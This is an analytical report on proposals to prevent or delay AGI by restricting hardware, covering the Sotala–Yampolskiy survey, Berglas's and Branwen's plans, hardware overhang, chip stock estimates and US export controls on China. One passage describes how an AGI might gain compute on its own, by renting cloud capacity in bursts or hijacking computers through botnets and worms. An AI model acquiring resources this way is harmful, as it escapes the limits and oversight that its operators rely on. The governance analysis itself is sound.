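# Restricting hardware to prevent AGI: Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey and the leakage objections

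## What the survey says about restricting hardware

Hardware restriction means preventing or delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI) by putting legal limits on making, owning or using powerful computers. An AGI performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones, whereas present "narrow" AI does so only in particular domains such as chess. Because AI programs need computation, making fast computers scarce enough might prevent anyone from building or running an AGI. Early proposals would restrict the chips themselves, while most later ones would impose a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation ("compute") that anyone may use to train or run one AI system.

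Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed the literature on AGI risk in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). They give restricting hardware one short paragraph and reject it, along with every other proposal to give up AGI. Their reason is not that somebody could still reach AGI with the hardware left available, which this report calls the leakage objection. That objection has two forms. Algorithmic progress may reduce the computation AGI needs until the hardware the law still allows is enough. Or the world may already own enough hardware, in which case a limit on new machines comes too late. Sotala and Yampolskiy had the material for both forms and used it elsewhere in the survey for other purposes.

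Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser (2012), in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, opened a draft to public comment for a week in November 2012. MIRI published the finished work as a technical report in 2013, with Muehlhauser no longer listed as an author. The report had 82 pages and over 250 references. In his announcement of it, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of the field and said he had done the vast majority of the writing. The journal *Physica Scripta* published a revised version online in December 2014, in its 2015 volume.

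Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposals into three groups. Societal proposals are things that governments, researchers or the public could do. External constraints limit a finished AGI from outside, for instance by confining it to an isolated computer. Internal constraints are design choices that make the AGI's own motivations safe. The societal group starts with doing nothing and ends with relinquishment, which means giving up a line of technological development because of its dangers. Hardware restriction is listed under relinquishment. Sotala and Yampolskiy require any proposal to have some mechanism by which most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. A hardware limit that stopped most projects but missed a few would not meet this requirement.

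### Three sentences and a footnote

Section 3.5, on relinquishment, begins with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 wanted "war to the death" against machines before they destroyed humanity. Bill Joy suggested in 2000 that humanity might have to relinquish at least some aspects of AGI research, along with some nanotechnology and genetics research. Ray Kurzweil opposed such broad relinquishment but supported "fine-grained relinquishment", which would ban particular dangerous aspects of a technology while general work on it continued.

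The survey then turns to outright bans on AGI. Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues considered a ban that could be permanent or last only until society had worked out how to handle a conflict between human and robot values. Bill McKibben, writing mainly about genetic engineering, offered precedents for giving up a technology. China renounced seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently abandoned DDT, CFCs and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy find these precedents unconvincing. Japan fought in the Second World War, and China now has a navy. DDT and CFCs had reasonable alternatives, which AGI probably lacks, and American farmers grow modified crops widely.

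Section 3.5.2, "Restrict hardware", has three sentences. The first two describe Anthony Berglas's proposal to stop AGI research and outlaw the production of more powerful hardware. Berglas argued that people would very soon be able to build computers as powerful as human brains, so society should reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones. The third sentence covers the essayist Gwern Branwen's argument that Moore's law, the long-observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, depends on a small number of expensive, centralized chip factories, or fabs. Branwen argues that regulators could easily target these fabs and that nobody could develop one in secret.

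Sotala and Yampolskiy do not comment on either proposal there, except to note in a footnote that Berglas had told them he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. They give no reason for his change of mind. He may have accepted the leakage objection, but he could as easily have lost hope in the politics.

Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore Law* also fits the heading poorly. It discusses action against hardware research as a way to make AGI that programmers write from scratch more likely, and whole brain emulation (uploading) less likely. Emulation means running a detailed computer copy of a particular human brain. The aim is to influence which route to machine intelligence succeeds, so AGI could still be built.

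Berglas wrote that computers were "already almost powerful enough to host an artificial intelligence", whereas Sotala and Yampolskiy have him expecting brain-equivalent computers very soon. These are different claims, because a brain's computing capacity is only a guide to what an AGI would need. An efficient program might need much less, and an inefficient one more. Berglas's own wording is closer to the leakage objection. If present computers are nearly powerful enough, a modest improvement in algorithms could make AGI possible even with hardware frozen at present speeds. In either wording, though, Berglas uses the claim to argue for restriction. He reasons that the hardware is almost there, so the world must act at once and go as far as destroying machines. A critic could start from the same premise and conclude that the world is too late, but Sotala and Yampolskiy, who report Berglas's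 reasoning, do not draw that conclusion.

### The verdict

Section 3.5.3 disposes of bans and hardware limits together. Laid out as an argument, it runs:

1. Relinquishment proposals suffer from many of the same problems as regulation, and to a greater extent.
2. Nobody has successfully relinquished, for good, a general, multi-use technology similar to AGI.
3. There seem to be no theoretical reasons to believe that relinquishment would work in the future.
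4. So relinquishment is not "a viable class of proposals".

The argument does not depend on how much hardware an AGI needs, and would be the same even if AGI required a computer the size of a city.

The first premise comes from section 3.3, on regulating research. Sotala and Yampolskiy hold that regulation must be global, since a single uncooperative nation might be enough for catastrophe, and they cite nuclear disarmament and climate change as evidence of how hard global cooperation is. AGI could give the first country to develop it an immense economic and military advantage, so limits in one country might encourage others to go faster. James Miller, an economist they cite often, argues that a nation that believed it was losing the arms race might launch a nuclear first strike, and that companies would take risks on the theory that a rival would otherwise take them first. AGI also needs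 much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, which would make secret development easier and a treaty hard to verify. Regulation might also fail if developers follow only the letter of the law, or if interest groups distort it.

Of these problems, defection and arms races apply fully to hardware. A country that kept its fast computers while others gave theirs up would gain a great deal even if AGI never arrived, so the temptation to defect may be worse than under a ban on AGI research alone. Secrecy is a smaller problem for hardware. Branwen argues for policing the fabs because programmers are too hard to find, which directly answers the concern in section 3.3 about hidden AGI projects. The survey reports this argument on the same page as its verdict, but neither rebuts it nor allows for it. The difficulty of defining AGI also shrinks. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argue that no clear line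 separates narrow AI from AGI, which leaves a regulator unsure what to prohibit, but a limit on processor speed needs no definition of AGI. The survey's "to a greater extent" is therefore plausible for relinquishment in general, but doubtful for hardware on these two points.

The more important gap in the second premise is that it concerns only technologies given up for good. Many people who want to restrict hardware want time, say to work out how to make AGI safe, and the lack of precedent for permanent renunciation is weak evidence about whether a twenty-year delay is possible. Sotala and Yampolskiy dismiss McKibben's example of Japan giving up firearms because Japan fought in the Second World War, some three centuries later. The example fails as permanent relinquishment, but three centuries would be ample for anyone hoping to postpone AGI. The case is still a weak model, since Japan was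 one country giving up a weapon that others kept, and an AGI delay has to hold everywhere. The first premise still counts against a temporary limit, because a delay also needs cooperation for as long as it lasts.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's support for regulation makes the gap harder to ignore. In section 3.3.5 they admit that regulation faces great difficulties but are "generally supportive" of it, because many technologies have been successfully regulated internationally and because an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible scenarios. The second reason applies equally to relinquishment, if relinquishment could work, so precedent is nearly their only stated reason for preferring regulation. Yet the regulation they discuss includes bans. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards with powers over AGI research ranging from supervision to complete prohibition. Grant Wilson proposed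 a treaty requiring states to regulate dangerous research, or even prohibit it temporarily, once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern. A temporary limit on hardware, imposed by treaty, looks much more like Wilson's plan than like Butler's war on machines. If Sotala and Yampolskiy had classed it as regulation, their stated reasons would have counted partly in its favor.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument is stronger against Berglas's version. Computers are as general-purpose as any technology, and he wanted people to destroy ones they already had, which has no close precedent.

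Yampolskiy now wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough and that humanity should never create it. One can support a ban while thinking it unlikely to happen.

### Where the leakage material is

The parts of the leakage objection appear mostly in section 2, where Sotala and Yampolskiy explain why AGI might be dangerous. They list three ways in which AGIs could suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. The first is an abrupt form of algorithmic progress, a conceptual breakthrough that makes it possible to run AGIs on far less hardware. Their concern is that AGIs that need so little hardware could multiply quickly, and they don't discuss how the breakthrough would affect a legal limit on hardware.

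Section 2.3.1 discusses hardware overhang, in which more computing power exists than AGI software would need, so the software could immediately run fast and in many copies. To show that this might happen, Sotala and Yampolskiy compare supercomputers with estimates of the human brain. Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Nick Bostrom at about 10¹⁷. Computer speed is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, while a total amount of compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. The ratios below are calculated from the survey's figures for November 2012.

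| Supercomputer | Speed in FLOPS | Relative to Moravec's estimate | Relative to Bostrom's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest in the world | 10¹⁶ | 100 times | one tenth |
| 500th fastest | 10¹³ | one tenth | one ten-thousandth |

Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that operations per second and FLOPS are not directly comparable and that no reliable conversion exists, so every ratio in the table could be off by an unknown factor. Even if the ratios are accurate, they do not settle whether enough hardware already existed. By Moravec's estimate, the best machine of 2012 could have run a hundred brains' worth of computation, so a ban on faster processors would have come too late. A freeze might still have mattered if Bostrom's estimate is right, because that machine would have been ten times too slow. The figures also cover only the computation needed to run a mind, not the computation needed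 to train one or to find the right program.

Hardware overhang is a reason to want a restriction, but once the overhang has grown large enough, it is also a reason to expect the restriction to fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that hardware will keep improving while software lags, until the first AGI arrives when there is enough hardware to run thousands or millions of copies, perhaps thinking much faster than people do. Slower hardware growth would leave less spare capacity. Goertzel and Pitt make a related point in section 3.3.3 when they argue for developing AGI early, while hardware is still primitive enough to keep progress slow and gradual.

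The section also describes how an AGI might gain access to existing hardware. It could rent computing power by the hour from companies such as Amazon and Google, and by spending all its money in a short period it could briefly get much more than its budget would suggest. It could also break into computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates of up to 350,000 computers for the largest botnets (networks of hijacked machines), and the Slammer worm, which infected at least 75,000 within half an hour. A law that only slowed new chips would leave both routes open, though Sotala and Yampolskiy do not say so.

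Sotala and Yampolskiy come closest to the objection in section 3.4.3, where they consider whether uploading could arrive before AGI. Emulating a brain might mean reproducing its low-level details, which would take a lot of computing power, while an AGI might be designed around high-level principles chosen because they need little computation on existing hardware. They borrow Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that it is much easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it carries passengers. They also give an analogy for the other side, that someone who knows no architecture may do better to copy a sturdy house than to design a new one. If the first analogy is right, a hardware limit would hold back emulation much more than AGI, which is the asymmetry Gwern wanted to exploit. Sotala and Yampolskiy use it only to doubt that uploads would come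 first.

The missing step does not appear in the survey's other versions or in the comments from its early readers. Sotala and Yampolskiy took the 2012 draft down after its week of comments, and the comments that remain under the announcement are about other topics, such as whether an AI would be better or worse off if it could reason only in Bayesian terms. One reader of the 2013 report did object online that regulating AI was impractical, but on the grounds that nobody had the monitoring to enforce it. When Sotala and Yampolskiy reworked the survey for a book in 2017, they split it into a chapter on the risks, which has the brain and supercomputer figures, and a chapter on the responses, which has the footnote on Berglas.

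## Berglas's ban on faster computers and the hardware already built

Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, argues for a hardware ban on the grounds that chips are easier to control than programs. He expects knowledge of how to write an intelligent program to spread whatever the law says, and once the field gets close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could finish one. Fast processors are much harder to make because they require ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and large teams from many specialties. In the draft of January 2012, Berglas therefore proposes a moratorium on faster computers, which would make the chips illegal and "starve" any AI of processing power. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe him as wanting to stop AGI research too, but in this draft he compares stopping research to stopping the spread of knowledge.

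Berglas models his ban on the control of nuclear fuel. Anyone with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium can make an atomic bomb fairly easily, but producing the fuel is very hard, so governments control it. He thinks this is why people are still alive. For readers who would miss fast computers, he imagines a safe, affordable car that runs on plutonium. He says society would refuse it because nobody wants plutonium scattered everywhere. The two cases differ in timing, however, because governments controlled bomb fuel before households had any, while households were already full of computers by 2012.

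Berglas does not expect the ban to hold forever, but he hopes it might delay annihilation by a few decades or centuries. Researchers could use that time to look for a "friendly" AI that would not harm people, and he sees no reason why hardware limits should prevent this work. But he calls friendly AI probably wishful thinking, because he thinks evolution would favor whichever AI was best at dominating the world. Berglas, who mentions his two little daughters, values the delay mostly for its own sake.

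### Why Berglas would destroy existing computers

In his draft, Berglas raises one leakage objection himself, writing that "one major problem" with his moratorium is that general-purpose computers may already have enough power to support intelligence, particularly if somebody combines them into supercomputers or botnets. He answers that society should ideally weaken new processors and destroy existing ones. He suggests a processor speed of 10 megahertz and 1 megabyte of memory, about the power of a desktop in 1990 and by his reckoning a thousand times weaker than the machines of 2012. He argues that this would be enough for virtually all the most useful applications, except perhaps games with high-definition graphics. He does not mention weather forecasting, medical imaging or scientific simulation, which would suffer far more than word processing.

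The urgency of the destruction depends on how close existing computers come to matching a brain, which Berglas estimates from their ability to understand speech. Ordinary desktops could do this with almost human competence. In people, a few fairly well-defined areas do this work, and he puts them at "well over 0.01%" of the brain's volume. If one desktop does the work of 0.01% of a brain, 10,000 desktops do the work of a whole one. Since the true share is larger, he treats 10,000 as more than enough.

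Berglas rightly calls this analysis crude. Volume is a poor measure of computation. Also, the speech programs of 2012 mostly turned sound into text, whereas the brain areas he lists also work out what the speaker means and help to produce a reply. If a desktop did only a tenth of what those brain areas do, the number of desktops could be ten times higher, so 10,000 is not really an upper limit.

His own figures for neurons give a very different answer. He says the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with an average of 7,000 connections and firing about 200 times per second. That makes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ signals per second, close to Bostrom's estimate of the brain's speed. A desktop of the time performed several billion operations per second. If it performed three billion, and each signal took one operation, matching a brain would take about 47 million desktops.

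The estimate of the brain's computing power matters because botnets combine many machines. The largest botnet that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite had 350,000 computers. If 10,000 desktops match one brain, that botnet had the computing power of 35 brains. If every computer were a thousand times weaker, matching a brain would take 10 million of them, and the same botnet would have 0.035 of a brain's power. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing power, using the three-billion-operation desktop.

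| Estimate of the brain | Desktops per brain | Botnet before the cut, in brains | Botnet after the cut, in brains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berglas, from speech | 10,000 | 35 | 0.035 |
| Moravec, 10¹⁴ operations per second | 33,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Berglas's neuron figures | 47 million | 0.0075 | 0.0000075 |

These figures don't include communication overhead, so they overstate the botnet's usable computing power. Hijacked home computers exchange data slowly, and splitting a program across millions of machines with 1 megabyte each would be even harder.

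On either of the first two estimates, a ban on new chips alone leaves the overhang in place, because the botnet would still equal 35 or 10 brains. The cut removes the overhang only if nearly everyone complies. If the authorities missed one desktop in ten, a botnet with the same mix of machines would still equal about 3.5 brains on the higher estimate. This is a serious problem for the plan, because Berglas chose to regulate hardware on the grounds that chip-making is more concentrated than programming, and existing computers are as scattered as programmers. On the neuron figures, even the largest botnet never came near a brain, so there was much less reason to destroy existing machines.

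### Few insights or much hardware

Berglas also writes that the speed of modern hardware rarely limits AI research, because the real obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the software. He suspects that the missing software is short, noting that the whole human genome would fit on an audio CD. He multiplies the genome's 700 megabytes by the share that encodes genes (1.5%), the share of those genes that might concern intelligence (10%) and the difference between chimpanzees and people (1%), and gets about 0.01 megabytes. He concludes that a very few clever insights might solve the problem of AI quite suddenly.

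If researchers lack insights rather than computers, a hardware ban won't slow them down much. A hundred copies of a 0.01-megabyte program would fit in the memory that Berglas would still allow.

Berglas could reply that a short program may need a great deal of computation. The genome is closer to a recipe for a brain that can learn, and what the brain learns over the following years takes far more room to store than the recipe. At one byte per connection, his figures for neurons imply 700 terabytes, or the memory of 700 million capped machines. On this view, the ban doesn't restrict research and takes effect only when somebody tries to run the resulting program. The plan then depends on AGI needing more computation than the remaining machines can supply, and the sudden insights he expects could reduce that need.

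Berglas's remark that hardware rarely limits AI is also out of date, which helps his proposal. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that chip production now limits how fast the industry can add computing power for AI. A ban on new chips would therefore slow the industry immediately, which it would not have done in 2012.

Berglas later abandoned the plan, as the survey's footnote records, and marked the 2012 draft as superseded. In his later book, *When Computers Can Think*, he turned to whether computers could be self-aware, create original ideas and develop their own goals. There were already grounds for doubting the plan in the draft, where he concedes that existing hardware may be enough for AGI and makes stronger controls conditional on political will.

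### Two overhang arguments

People use "overhang" for two objections that have opposite implications for a ban on chip production. One is that the ban comes too late, because existing chips are enough to run an AGI. The other is an objection to pausing AI training. If factories keep making chips while nobody trains larger models, developers will have a stockpile when the pause ends, and progress will jump. A production ban would keep that stockpile from growing.

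Whether a ban would come too late depends on how much hardware already exists. The best public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated sales by the largest designers of AI chips. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Those designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and an estimated 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026.

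A second estimate is similar. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that as of July more than 60 very large sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million H100s, which is probably too high for July because some of the sites were still under construction.

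On paper, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. By Bostrom's estimate of the brain's computing power, 50 of these chips equal one brain. By Moravec's, one chip equals 20 brains. Comparing chips with brains is as uncertain as it was in 2012, but on either estimate there are now ample chips to run a program as efficient as the brain. If somebody wrote such a program, a ban on new chips could not stop them from running it. But creating the program might take far more computation than running it, so the existing chips could still be too few for that.

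Chips wear out, so a production ban would eventually reduce the existing stock, but it would have to last for years to do so. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's data-center chips at three to six years. With capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, about 85% of it is less than two years old. If governments banned production today and every chip lasted exactly six years, 85% of the stock would still be working after four years and none after six. If every chip lasted three years, 85% would still be working after one year and none after three. Owners who could not buy replacements would also try to keep old chips running for longer.

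A better reply is that governments can find most of the existing hardware. Berglas would have had to collect desktops from homes and offices, but AI developers now rely on specialized chips in large data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so two governments could register most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) already breaks down ownership by company, and a government could order owners to report what they hold.

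The largest installations are also hard to hide. The data center that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has computing capacity equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. If the growth reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continues, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will use two million chips and need 9 gigawatts.

But a register works much better against large projects than against small ones. If 1% of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents went unregistered, that would be 500,000, enough for 10,000 brains by Bostrom's estimate. The 50 chips needed for each brain would fit in one room. Registration could therefore stop an AGI that needs a giant data center, but would probably miss one that runs on a few racks. The central question in the dispute is which kind comes first, and counting chips can't answer it.

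The stockpile argument concerns a pause on training that doesn't restrict chip production. Suppose governments forbid anyone to train larger models for two years while computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. When the pause ends, developers have almost seven times as much computing power as when it began, and can use it all for the next model immediately. Without the pause, they would have had the same computing power on the same date, but they would also have trained a series of intermediate models, and safety researchers and governments could have learned from each one. The pause replaces several small steps with one large one, and that step is even larger if researchers spend the two years improving their algorithms in small experiments.

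This is a good argument against a long pause on training alone, but a much weaker one against a short pause, since six months at the same rate would add only about 60% to the stock. It also assumes that chip sales would continue at the same pace, although companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy. Companies would still want more chips to run the models they already had. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to process them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so much of the demand comes from elsewhere.

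Adding a production ban to the pause removes most of the jump. The stock would stop growing and eventually shrink as chips failed. Designers might have much faster chips ready when the ban ended, but factories could not mass-produce them immediately because, as CNAS notes, new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Berglas's moratorium on new chips may be too late to keep an AGI off existing machines, but it could prevent a stockpile without requiring anyone to destroy computers.

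## Branwen's argument for regulating chip factories, and the test of export controls

Berglas's plan was hard to carry out because households already owned the computers he wanted to weaken. *Slowing Moore's Law* (Branwen, 2012) focuses on chip factories instead. The argument, which Branwen has since revised, is that the speed of hardware improvement affects which kinds of AI arrive, and that governments can slow Moore's law by regulating the small number of factories that make the world's chips. Branwen argues that governments can control these factories, which are too big to hide and very expensive to replace.

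Branwen's main aim, though, is to delay whole brain emulation rather than AGI. The estimates Branwen uses for emulating a brain run from 10¹⁸ FLOPS, if a coarse model of groups of neurons is enough, to 10⁴³, if the emulation must track single molecules. Projections at the time had supercomputers reaching the first figure in 2019 and the second in 2111. An AGI might need as much computing power, if it were as inefficient as an emulated brain, or far less, if there are efficient algorithms that evolution never found. Slower progress in hardware therefore favors AGI over emulation, while slower progress in software would do the reverse.

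The idea that AGI might need so little hardware is somewhat less plausible now, because the AI systems of 2026 were built with huge numbers of chips as well as new ideas. So a limit on chip factories would probably slow AGI more than Branwen expected.

Branwen also declines to argue that anyone *should* slow hardware. Branwen notes that people disagree about whether uploads would be good, that more expensive computing would hurt poor countries in particular, and that slower economic growth leads to deaths. Justifying a slowdown despite this would take a very solid case, "a case I cannot make nor will make here". The rest of the essay is only about whether slowing Moore's law is feasible.

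### Fab costs and the Thai floods

Moore's law had held for about 60 years by 2012, but Branwen argues that this doesn't show it is unstoppable, because nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had subsidized chip research throughout, and the main chip-making countries had avoided major wars.

The first evidence for concentration is the rising cost of chip factories. In nominal dollars, a factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. According to an industry saying known as Moore's second law, or Rock's law, the cost doubles every three or four years. Branwen's figures imply a doubling about every seven years, which is still fast enough to drive companies out of the industry. Branwen's later additions continue the trend, with an estimate of more than $32 billion for a factory planned for 2028.

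Chipmakers name each generation of their process after a feature size in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at 130 nm, but only five could at 22 or 20 nm. The leading edge has since become more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Branwen treats chip factories as the supply chain's bottleneck, but a regulator today could start with ASML.

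Branwen thinks the industry couldn't cheaply respond to regulation by scattering into many small fabs. Chipmakers improve and their costs fall as they produce more, so splitting up production would raise prices and slow progress, which is what the regulator wanted. A secret fab wouldn't be easy to run either, since it would need specialized construction, enormous amounts of purified water and a lot of power, around 60 megawatts in one case.

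Branwen uses hard drives to show how much a disruption can cost. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives, and prices roughly doubled. Branwen assumed that storage prices would keep halving every year from the high price of August 2012, without returning to the earlier trend, but they stayed well above even that forecast.

The last column of the table below starts from the same price but applies the slower rate of decline seen at Backblaze, a backup company that Branwen quotes. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by 45% from January 2009 to January 2011, whereas halving every year would have cut it by 75%.

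| Date | Branwen's prediction, GB per dollar | Observed | At Backblaze's pre-flood rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2013 | 27 | 22 | 24 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23 | 27 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 30 | 32 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 | 36 |

Most of the gap between 79 and 33 therefore comes from the assumed trend, so it is weak evidence of the floods' effect. But Branwen's main point still holds after the correction. A drive Branwen bought in March 2011 already gave 29 gigabytes per dollar. At Backblaze's rate, the figure should have reached about 82 by August 2014, so buyers were still some three years behind, long after the factories had reopened. One reader had predicted in 2012 that prices would return to their old trend within a year or so, because research had continued during the floods, but they did not.

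The implications for processors are less clear. The hard-drive industry was merging into three companies at the time, which weakened competition, and long-term contracts also kept prices up. Branwen answers that outsiders rarely know such peculiarities before a disruption, and that the processor industry surely has its own. That is fair, but it means we can only guess the size of any effect on processors. The case also concerns the price of storage, whereas an AI developer cares about the total computing power available, and a rich one will pay a high price for it.

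Another reader argued similarly in 2012 that buyers would pay ten times as much for chips if they had to, so the industry could survive much higher costs. Branwen replied that this seemed unlikely, since the most expensive Intel processor at one retailer cost $1,050. The reader has turned out to be right, at least about AI. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. A rule that only made chips more expensive would do little to stop the largest developers.

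### Whether producers would agree

In 2012 the leading fabs were all in the United States or allied countries, but the architect of China's Loongson processor expected to match Intel by about 2031. Branwen was pessimistic about the politics of slowing chip progress and considered it a remote possibility that China would join such a plan. Economic growth is the Chinese government's chief mandate, and companies with billions invested in fabs would fight any limit. China also tends to see international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it, and feels entitled to do whatever the West did during its own development. Branwen expected many of these attitudes to change by 2040, but not with enough certainty to rely on it.

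Branwen uses nuclear weapons to argue that control is at least possible. Unlike Berglas, who had compared chips to bomb fuel, Branwen compares the progress of chips to the progress of bombs. In the 1940s many people expected nuclear weapons to spread to one country after another, yet 67 years after Hiroshima Branwen counted only eight nuclear powers. The latecomers' bombs are crude. To keep up a Moore's law of bombs, North Korea would have to double their power about every 18 months, and would soon need designs that neither superpower ever built. Branwen concludes that the cutting edge of a technology is much easier to suppress than decades-old versions of it. This helps a hardware restriction only if AGI needs cutting-edge chips.

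When Branwen posted the essay for discussion in 2012, a critic objected that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails for political reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed no controls on the arsenals of the five countries that already had the bomb. Those countries could form a cartel that served their immediate interests, and they had the military power to enforce it. A limit on chips would hurt every country that signed, as cuts in carbon emissions do, so the major producers would never agree to it. Even if they did, China could ignore the agreement.

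Branwen answered that experts had been just as sure that nuclear non-proliferation would fail, and that advancing chip technology is technically harder than building a nuclear bomb. Countries also have less to gain from making chips than from making bombs, because chips are interchangeable goods and most of their value goes to their buyers. Branwen asked how many decades China would need to catch up without foreign suppliers.

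The critic had the stronger argument on whether producers would agree, since most of Branwen's answers are about how hard the engineering is. When the United States alone had the bomb, it could have pressed for a world authority with exclusive control of nuclear weapons, but it chose an arms race. Branwen's question about China was still a good one, and there is now some evidence on it.

### Export controls on China

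In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It has broadly tightened the rules since, and the United States also restricts the machines that make such chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get to develop and use the most advanced AI. The controls are close to what the critic called a cartel, since the countries that control the supply are denying it to a rival.

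The policy has not been consistent. In April 2025 the department began to require a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it relented in July. China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the faster H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Chinese customs officials initially blocked the H200, according to reports cited by TIME. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, Huawei was on course to take the largest share of China's AI chip market that year, with H200 shipments stalled. China's own restrictions therefore caused some of its chip shortage, which makes it harder to judge how well the export controls work.

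Smuggling is the most familiar leak. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The best later estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first starts with known allegations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for error, and then scales them up on the assumption that investigators detect only about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each one sells. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows the real detection rate.

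A few large operations account for most of the known cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Trade statistics are also inconsistent, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 but Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

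Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, but only 3% of the world's. A third is a serious failure if the goal is to hold China back. Smuggling 3% is less serious if the goal is to keep the whole world below some level of computing power, but it is still a lot, since 50 H100s equal a human brain on Bostrom's estimate and the smuggled chips would therefore equal some 13,000 brains.

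Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, and until recently this was mostly legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Cassia King estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese customers rented a fifth of the 9 million, they would add 1.8 million, far more than smugglers brought in.

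The US government moved to close this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since November 19, an exporter anywhere in the world needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. Because of the risk that chips will travel on to China, the rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

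The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The threshold is low enough to obstruct the training of a leading model, as the rule is meant to do. But 750 H100s have the computing power of 15 brains by Bostrom's estimate and 15,000 by Moravec's, so a rule with the same threshold would be no use against an AGI as efficient as a brain.

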